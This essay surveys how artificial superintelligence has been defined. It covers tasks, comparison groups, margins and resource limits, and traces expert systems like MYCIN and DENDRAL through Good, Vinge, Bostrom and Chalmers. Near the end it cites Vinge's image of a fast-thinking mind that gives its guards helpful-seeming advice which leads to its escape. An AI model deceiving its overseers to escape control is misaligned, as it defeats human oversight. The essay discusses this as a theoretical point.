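# Defining artificial superintelligence: competence across all tasks or deep specialist expertise

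## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) refers to AI systems that exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks. Writers usually explain it by contrasting it with narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). A narrow system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher writing in 2026, gives the examples of programs that recognise zip codes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam. AGI has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though authors set the exact level differently.

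A narrow system can be far better than any person at its task. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any single human for at least a decade, and nobody calls it AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained the term's origin in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Around 2000, some researchers felt that colleagues who built single-purpose machines, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, had lost sight of the field's original goal, so they called that goal "AGI".

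The common ranking of narrow AI, AGI and ASI mixes two quantities, breadth and depth. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do at a stated level. Depth is how well it does one kind of task, measured against the people who are best at it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this ranking, defining narrow AI as a system that performs one function at human level or better, AGI as one that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and ASI as one that surpasses humans in virtually all domains. The step from narrow AI to AGI adds breadth and may well lose depth, while the step from AGI to ASI adds depth and keeps the breadth.

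For a long time this hardly mattered. If machines had improved smoothly, Toner argues, they would have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. Real systems have turned out to be uneven (often called jaggedness), far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so a system may satisfy one definition years before it satisfies another. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner considers "superintelligence" just as fuzzy, but still usable as a rough direction because it is further from present systems.

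### The four choices

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) start with the word "super" and ask on which tasks a system must outperform humans, and which humans it must outperform. A usable definition must also specify by how much, and under what limits of time and resources. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves much the same parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

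A definition of superintelligence has to settle which tasks count, and most writers count only cognitive ones. Mitchell attributes this to robots' continued difficulty handling objects, which gradually led people to use "AGI" to mean whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A definition also has to say whether a system must exceed humans at "most", "virtually all" or "all" of these tasks. A system that beats people at 95 of 100 tasks and fails completely at the other five exceeds humans at most tasks but not all, and whether it does so at "virtually all" is open to interpretation. The result also depends on how scores are combined. An average lets very strong results on some tasks offset failures on others, while a rule based on the weakest result does not. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" partly because there is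 no standard distribution of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities. The scale of AGI levels that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 separates narrow systems from general ones but does not specify how many tasks make a system general, as Scientific American noted.

A definition of superintelligence has to specify the comparison group, meaning the people the system is measured against. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to systems that "outperform humans", and Google's to AI "at least as capable as humans". Fletcher and Khan observe that either could mean the best human at a task, a random one, an average one, or even humanity as a whole. These groups set very different standards because human skill is so specialised. Most adults cannot read an X-ray or draft a contract, so a system that does both badly still outperforms them. Outperforming a practitioner,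 meaning a person trained in the task, is much harder.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one definition that requires AI to carry out most professions at least as well as "a typical human", and another that requires it to match or exceed the best professionals. Since a typical human cannot practise most professions, the report takes "a typical human" to mean a typical practitioner. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual as its standard and expressly excludes the combined knowledge of all such individuals.

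A definition has to settle **by what margin** a superintelligence must outperform humans. The 2023 scale uses percentiles. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) tabulates it, an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "superhuman" one outperforms 100% of humans. But percentiles can't distinguish a chess program slightly stronger than the world champion from one that no human will ever beat, because both outperform 100% of humans. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) paraphrases the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition as an intellect "significantly superior" to humanity. That definition requires a gap but doesn't give its size.

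Genewein and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing ASI with larger groups of humans. Their ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem. They also considered calling a system superintelligent if a large group of humans working with it does no better than the system alone. They set this aside, partly because it invites people to conclude that humans have become obsolete, when humans would still be needed to get from the system the things that humans find worthwhile.

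Every comparison between an ASI and people assumes some limits on each side's time, money and tools, even if they are unstated, so a definition needs to specify them. Better technology makes people more capable, and without limits they could match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore give their human experts ten years and only the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. They expect the ASI to finish the same work perhaps ten times faster, so it would have about one year to do what 20,000 experts would do in 200,000 person-years.

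The machine's main resource is test-time compute, the computation that a trained system uses on a single problem. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate, which they regard as conservative, that the cost of a fixed workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Under a ceiling of $1 million per problem, a system that needed $1 billion would fail today and pass in five years without having changed.

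In three of the four definitions below, the wording contains no such limit.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High-level machine intelligence", in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Most human professions | Typical practitioner | At least equal | None given |
| "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", in the same work | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Best professionals | Equal or better | None given |
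| AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Median human | Roughly equal | None given |
| ASI, in Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster | Ten years and 2010 technology for the humans |

Researchers disagree about how precisely a definition needs to settle these choices. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and think a rough description is enough, provided the distance between AGI and ASI is large. *The Relativity of AGI* disagrees, calling "human-level" a sociological comparison that cannot support a theoretical definition. A rough description seems adequate for asking how AI might develop from one level to another, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular system has reached a given level.

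Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of definition and evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. The families based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles and the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and the economic family could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact tally should not be relied on. Even with a different scorer, the verdict would still depend on the definition, because the families measure different things.

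### Fast judgement and deliberate reasoning

A test's time limit also affects what kind of thinking it measures. Psychologists have long distinguished two kinds. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) reviewed a large and rather disconnected literature and found that almost all the researchers in it separated rapid, automatic, unconscious processes from slow, deliberative, conscious ones. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave these their best-known names, System 1 and System 2. Kahneman popularized the names in *Of 2 Minds*, the opening chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

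Kahneman's example of fast judgement is a photograph of an angry woman. Viewers notice her anger as quickly as her dark hair, without trying. His example of deliberate reasoning is 17 × 24. Most people have to recall the method they learned at school, work through its steps and hold an intermediate result in mind until they reach 408, and their pupils dilate as they do it.

Fast judgement and deliberate reasoning usually differ in speed, but *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) does not define them that way. People arguing about AI generally do, taking fast judgement to be an answer that comes at once, without intermediate steps, and deliberate reasoning to be an answer that someone reaches through a sequence of steps. The paper instead defines Type 1 processing, its term for the intuitive kind, as processing that runs autonomously once something triggers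 it and makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Type 2 processing does load working memory, and it lets a person reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. On this account, Type 1 supplies a default answer, which Type 2 may or may not change.

Quick answers are not always worse than slow ones. A chess master can see a strong move at a glance because years of practice have made the skill automatic, and Kahneman classes this as System 1 thinking. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to attribute all errors to Type 1 processing or all correct answers to Type 2.

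Some critics doubt that there are two kinds of processing and think a single process, applied with more or less effort, would explain the same results. The evidence against them includes experiments with syllogisms that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983. One argument stated that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, and concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable but does not follow, and people accepted it 71% of the time. They accepted an argument of the same form only 10% of the time when it ended in the unbelievable conclusion that some millionaires are not rich people. When later experimenters put people under time pressure, or gave them something else to remember while they reasoned, people reasoned less logically and relied more on belief. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, we would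 expect more guessing, which would have weakened the effect of belief as well. Evans and Stanovich also cite brain imaging in which different areas are active when people follow logic and when they follow belief.

Kahneman calls his two systems, one for intuition and one for reasoning, "fictitious characters" and adds that no one part of the brain is home to either. Evans and Stanovich went further and dropped the labels System 1 and System 2, because they suggest exactly two systems, when the intuitive kind covers many different processes, from emotional regulation to well-practised skills. The same caution applies even more to machines. A program that answers in half a second may work nothing like human intuition, and a time limit in a definition of ASI restricts only how long a system may take to answer.

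### Four imaginary systems

Four hypothetical cases help distinguish the choices involved in defining superintelligence. People who define it differently will disagree about which cases, if any, qualify.

System A is the best in the world at one speciality, such as diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina, and useless at everything else. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on which tasks the definition includes.

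System B works in every occupation, from nursing to tax law to structural engineering, at the level of an average practitioner. No human has ever had that range, yet roughly half the people in each occupation do the job better. Whether B counts as superintelligent depends on the comparison group, which could be a random adult, the leading specialist in each field, or any one person's whole range of abilities. It also depends on the margin the definition requires, since B has no lead over the average practitioner.

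System C answers any question instantly but does not improve with more time. Its human rivals can barely finish reading the question in one second, but given a year they will improve their answers while C's stay the same. C tests how a definition handles time limits. It also tests the margin required over experts, because the definition must settle whether giving the same answer as an expert, only much sooner, counts as exceeding the expert.

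System D performs poorly in the first minute but better than any expert after a month. It might look mediocre in an hour-long exam, but it would beat everyone on a research problem with a deadline more than a month away. Whether D counts as superintelligent therefore also depends on how much time and what resources the definition allows, since someone has to pay for the month.

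## General reasoning against expert knowledge, 1950 to 1991

The best-known early standard for machine intelligence required no expertise. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to tell which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, the players are a machine and a human, and the interrogator has to identify the human.

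Turing predicted that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Meeting this standard requires breadth, since an interrogator can bring up almost any subject, but very little depth. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and the player declines, claiming it could never write poetry. This is a good answer because most people would say the same.

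Great ability can count against a machine in Turing's test. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the correct total at once would reveal itself. Turing took seriously the objection that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but he replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine could pass anyway. The test therefore cannot measure ability above the human level. I. J. Good's 1965 concept of an "ultraintelligent machine" starts from such ability.

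In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran a five-minute, three-party version of Turing's test. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona, for the human 73% of the time. That rate is well above the one Turing forecast for about 2000. But the interrogators were judging which participant was human, and a system can pass for a person without being able to do any specialist's job.

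### A method for any problem

The American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, tried to build a general reasoner directly. Their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was the subject of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that reduced differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a smaller goal of making the operation applicable and worked on that goal the same way.

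In one short example of the method, the program has to turn the logical expression "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed list of rewriting rules.

1. The two halves are in the wrong order, so the program applies a rule that swaps them. This gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The left half contains "if... then" where the target has "or". The program considers one rule that changes such connectives, finds that preparing the expression for it would be no easier than the original task, and drops it.
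3. It tries another rule, which turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". This gives "(P or Q) and R".
4. P and Q are in the wrong order, so the program swaps them and reaches the target.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page on the program, gives the complete record of this proof, which contains sixteen goals and subgoals.

The method was attractive because nothing in it is specific to logic. In 1969 George Ernst and Newell published a book in which GPS worked on eleven kinds of problem, including symbolic integration, the Tower of Hanoi and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The range was broad, but the problems were small. For each new kind, a person had to describe the possible situations, list the operations and state which operations reduce which differences. The method also handles problems badly when they require a step that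 seems to lead away from the goal, such as rowing people back across the river, because it picks steps that reduce the immediate difference between the current situation and the goal.

The larger obstacle is the number of possibilities. If ten operations are available at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step sequences. Means-ends analysis reduces that number only if the visible differences indicate the right operations, as they often do in a puzzle. In chemistry or medicine, most of what a specialist has learned is which possibilities are worth considering, and GPS had no such knowledge.

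### Knowledge instead of search

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded that researchers had been trying to improve the wrong part of their programs. He argued that a program's power comes mainly from a specialist's knowledge, and only secondarily from how general or clever its reasoning is. In 1971, he and two colleagues had argued that general problem-solvers were too weak to be the basis of high-performance systems. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated their reason, which was that the best general problem-solvers known are people, and people are weak and shallow outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

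The argument is good evidence that experts need specific knowledge, but weaker evidence against generality. The length of a human lifetime limits how many specialities one person can master, and a machine need not share that limit.

Feigenbaum's main example was DENDRAL, a program that he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began in 1965 to work out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how each added kind of knowledge reduces the number of possible structures for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N. The limits of three-dimensional space alone leave 42,867,912 ways to connect the atoms. Knowing how many bonds each atom forms reduces these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading the mass spectrograph, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments, reduce them to 1,284,792, and basic chemical principles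 to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting a further measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, leave one.

The first three additions together shrink the list by a factor of about 40, and the last by a factor of about a million. Clever searching is unnecessary once only one candidate remains. In this case, the particular rules that chemists apply to that kind of measurement mattered more than the amount of knowledge.

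Feigenbaum's view was unusual at first. In 1967, he recalled, people would tell him that DENDRAL sounded like good chemistry and then ask what it had to do with AI. Twenty years later, he and Douglas Lenat of MCC, a research company in Texas, named the view the "knowledge principle", which holds that a system performs complex tasks at a high level primarily because of the specific knowledge it can apply to them.

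MYCIN put the principle to work in medicine. A Stanford team began the program in 1972 to advise doctors on which antimicrobial drugs to give patients with serious infections. The team stored most of its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One well-known rule, put into ordinary language, is:

> IF the patient has a primary infection of the blood, and the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

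The number is a certainty factor, a rough measure of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplied the second factor by the doubt the first had left, then added the result to the first. Factors of 0.7 and 0.6 thus gave 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.88.

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the program's makers, explains that MYCIN mostly reasoned backwards. It began with something it needed to establish, such as the identity of an organism, found the rules that could establish it, and looked for the facts those rules required. It got those facts from other rules where it could, and otherwise asked the doctor.

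Because the rules were separate from the procedure that applied them, the Stanford group could test the knowledge principle by changing only the knowledge. They replaced the rules on infectious disease with 55 rules on lung function, drawn from one specialist and 100 patient records. Building the resulting program, PUFF, took under 50 hours of contact with the specialist. Feigenbaum reported that on 150 new cases it agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. The same simple reasoning procedure served two branches of medicine, although agreement with an expert shows only that the program reproduced expert opinion, which may be wrong.

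### The MYCIN evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN more strictly in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

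Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. Each specialist rated a prescription as equivalent to their own, as an acceptable alternative or as unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable, share of 80 ratings | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism, of 10 |
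|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford faculty | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average (3 to 5) | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The study found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, including the student, but reported no separate test showing that MYCIN was better than the faculty. MYCIN therefore performed about as well as the specialists on this task. That was still impressive, because the human prescribers could use any reference books and had no time limit, and three of the faculty would have qualified as evaluators.

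The ratings also show that "expert level" is hard to define when experts disagree. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the evaluators did. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Even the top scorer received unfavourable ratings 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few, although the team had tried the program on several hundred others.

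### Surprises and common knowledge

Programs like MYCIN needed relatively few rules to achieve depth. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules bring a program up to the level of a typical practitioner, and that as many again take it much of the way to the level of the best experts. Outside the task, however, performance collapsed. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined giving a skin disease diagnosis program a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The program might conclude that the car has measles, because it has no rule stating that cars do not catch diseases.

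They described this failure as falling off a plateau. People fall too, but their plateau is wider and the slope gentler. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, then common experience of electrical devices, such as turning them off and on again, and finally experience of machines in general, such as shaking them. An expert program lacks these weaker layers of general knowledge because its builders left them out to make it efficient. For example, a program that schedules machines in a factory might represent a milling machine without recording that its base plate is solid. If someone accidentally drills a hole in the plate, a worker can see that large parts will still rest on it and small ones may fall through, but the program cannot work that out.

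They argued that joining many such programs would not produce a general one. Each program relies on simplifications that conflict with those of the others, and linking broader fields requires more shared knowledge. If superintelligence is defined as a large collection of specialists, a system could therefore meet the definition and still fail on problems that fall between two fields.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's remedy was the "breadth hypothesis", which holds that intelligent performance often requires a problem-solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They kept the knowledge principle because they thought specialised knowledge still provided most of a problem-solver's power. They called the new claim a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the principle, and much of that evidence came from language.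 For example, to understand "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader has to know that people travel in aircraft and that the statue does not.

In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought a computer could hold the common knowledge it needed. Three rough estimates put the amount at about a million entries, one of them by multiplying 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 30 entries each. Writing the entries by hand would take about two centuries of one person's work, which a team could finish in roughly a decade for about $50 million. Lenat had already begun the work in a project called CYC. A longer version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, with a reply by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who doubted that a store of written facts could amount to understanding without an account of how a system uses them in the world.

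CYC continued for decades without giving machines general common sense. Large language models later acquired a great deal of common knowledge by training on text, without anyone entering it fact by fact. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the hopes they expected to fail. Their hypothesis has fared better than their method of entering knowledge by hand, because broad knowledge did help machines cope with unfamiliar requests.

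They said that their argument did not cover perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec made these abilities central to his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving in animals, while abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

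The paradox rests on chosen examples, and machines have since become much better at seeing. It is still a useful warning about breadth. When people think of intelligence, they tend to list tasks that people find difficult, so a system could do everything on such a list and still be unable to clear a table.

### Experts who answer fast

The knowledge principle helps explain why experts such as Kahneman's chess master can answer well at a glance, since knowledge removes the need to search. Lenat and Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. Research on human experts supports the connection between deep knowledge and speed.

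In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon, a co-inventor of the General Problem Solver (GPS), published a study of memory in chess. A master, a strong club player and a beginner saw positions from real games, each with about two dozen pieces, for five seconds and then tried to rebuild them from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three players recalled only a few.

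The results on random boards rule out the simplest explanation, that masters just have better memories. Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered a handful of these instead of many separate pieces. Their sample of three players was very small, and later work pooling many studies found that stronger players keep a small advantage on random boards, but the large advantage on real positions has held up well. A familiar pattern can also bring a suitable move to mind, which may explain how masters play so quickly.

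In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. They argued that novices follow explicit rules, but that experts have stopped using rules and see what a situation calls for because it resembles others they have experienced. Feigenbaum agreed that experts know more than they are aware of knowing, but believed that patient interviewing could turn that knowledge into rules. The Dreyfus brothers thought that an expert who is questioned gives only a beginner's rules, so a program built from them would fall short of expertise.

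They supported this with an informal experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. If good moves had depended on deliberate calculation, the arithmetic should have ruined his play. The experiment had one player and few controls, so it cannot show that experts never reason in steps. MYCIN's results also count against the claim that rules cannot reach expert level, at least in a narrow field where the relevant facts are already written down.

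However, experts in some fields make fast judgements that are confident and wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen or what to do, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess satisfies both conditions. Long-range political forecasting fails the first, so no amount of experience will help. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where the odds are stable but skilled players still lose hands.

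Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Feedback can also differ within one profession. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who see the effects of their decisions within minutes, with radiologists, who often hear little about whether their diagnoses were correct.

Klein's fire commanders usually considered only one course of action, which came to mind because the fire resembled earlier ones. If they had time, they then imagined carrying it out and looked for problems. They relied on both fast judgement and deliberate reasoning. The reasoning matters most when a fire looks familiar but isn't, because the first idea can then be wrong yet come just as quickly and feel just as certain.

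## Better than the best humans in nearly every field, 1965 to 2014

DENDRAL and MYCIN each did the work of specialists in one narrow field. In 1965, the year work on DENDRAL began, the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would beat the specialists in every field. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

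Good's definition sets a very high standard. "All" allows no exceptions, so a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except writing limericks would not qualify. "Any man however clever" means the machine must surpass the ablest person at each activity, which rules out System B, the imaginary worker who is average in every occupation. "Far" requires a wide margin, but Good did not specify how wide.

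*The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), used a looser phrase. It predicted "entities with greater than human intelligence" within thirty years, without specifying which humans or how much greater. These entities could be machines, computer networks together with their users, or people with very close links to computers. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that pair counts as one entity, it was already superhuman by the usual measure in 1993, though little had changed.

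Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997, returned to the best humans as the comparison group. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". "Practically every" allows for a few weaknesses, but Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that made great discoveries but could not persuade or comfort anybody would therefore not qualify. He did not specify what the intellect had to be made of, but he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are too loosely organised to be intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them.

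In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three levels of artificial intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The mouse comparison gives a rough idea of the margin, although nobody has a scale for measuring both gaps. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers shortened the definition of superintelligence to "intelligence of far greater than human levels", which omits the comparisons with a mouse and with the most intelligent human.

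Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives two definitions of superintelligence. The better-known one is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A later chapter requires it to greatly outperform "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". "Many" is less than "virtually all", so a system that excelled at science, engineering and strategy but was very poor at music and friendship might satisfy only the later definition. Bostrom admitted that his definition was vague and said he did not want to get stuck on terminology.

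| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | Far |
| Vinge, 1993 | Not stated | Humans | Any |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Practically every field | Best human brains | Much |
| Chalmers, 2010, AI+ | Intelligence in general | Most intelligent human | Any |
| Chalmers, 2010, AI++ | Intelligence in general | Most intelligent human | As a human exceeds a mouse |
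| Bostrom, 2014, main definition | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Great |
| Bostrom, 2014, later chapter | Many very general domains | Best current human minds | Great |

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online review of Bostrom's book, gives his definition with "exceeds" instead of "greatly exceeds", which would admit a system only slightly better than people. None of the definitions limits the system's cost. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 guide to the book, points out a similar gap in the phrase "human-level AI", which can mean matching a person at any price or for the price of hiring one.

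### Whether self-improvement requires breadth

Good used his definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since it would surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

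This argument uses only the machine's ability to design machines, so its skill at writing history or playing chess makes no difference. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had described the same explosion without any all-round definition. He required only a machine "good enough" to work on designing a better one.

His conclusion depends on this breadth, because people would still need to invent things unless machines could invent in medicine, farming and every other field. A machine that could only design other machines might start the process, but it would make human inventors unnecessary only if its successors had much wider abilities.

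The argument also has a gap, because a machine could be better than any person at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers closed this gap for the first round. If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. A designer better than any person can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself.

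For later rounds, we must also assume that each gain in intelligence brings a similar gain in the ability to design. Suppose each generation is 10% better than the one before. After 25 generations, the machines are nearly eleven times as good as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they never become more than about 21% better than the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treated this as the central question and called it the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a system gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

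Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that does not mention general intelligence. It starts from any ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, so repeated building increases it. The claim that the machines will also surpass us at something else we care about, such as science, is an additional one, and it needs separate evidence that the two abilities rise together.

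A system must start with more than the ability to improve itself in one respect. A compiler, for example, translates other programs into instructions for a computer, and a good one makes them run faster. If it compiles its own code, the new copy works faster but produces the same translations, so compiling it again gains nothing.

The economist Robin Hanson considered a wider starting point in *Fund UberTool?* (2008). He asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists approached by a company with a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the main improvements secret and use them to make its own tool developers more productive, round after round. Sets of tools often improve one another, but by Hanson's count, at most three bursts of such improvement were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. An investor should therefore ask what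 makes this set so unusual.

Hanson's history is a reason to doubt that a small set of tools would keep improving for long. Designing better computers takes mathematics, physics, manufacturing and the patience to find out why an experiment failed, and a system that lacks any of these will eventually be held back. Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis suggests the same, since hard problems often require knowledge from outside the field. Self-improvement therefore probably requires some breadth, but only across the tasks that go into making better machines. A definition that also requires social skills or general wisdom needs a different justification, such as an interest in whether machines could replace people in every role.

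### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, according to how a system comes to be better than people.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can, but faster by several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times human speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. The imaginary System C, which answers at once but never improves with more time, would not qualify, because a person with a year to think could do things that C cannot.

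Thinking faster does not speed up the rest of the world. A two-year drug trial would still take two years, which would feel like 20,000 years to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. Long-distance messages would also seem slow. A signal travelling halfway round the Earth at the speed of light takes about 0.07 seconds, which would feel like nearly 19 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

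Vinge called this form "weak superhumanity" and thought it could still be dangerous. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years to prepare advice that seemed helpful but led to an escape. But he doubted that speed could produce new kinds of insight, and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy life. "Strong superhumanity" would require something more than speed, though he found it hard to describe what.

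The dog example shows what speed leaves unchanged, but it is less convincing as an argument about fast human minds. People produced a great deal of science over the last thousand years with much the same brains throughout, while dogs produced none. A human mind given a thousand years could at least write things down and correct its mistakes from the start, although it would be working alone and science was the work of many people.

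Good had thought speed would not be enough for a different reason. He thought a computer's parts would probably work about a million times faster than the brain's, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a very large number of operations at once.

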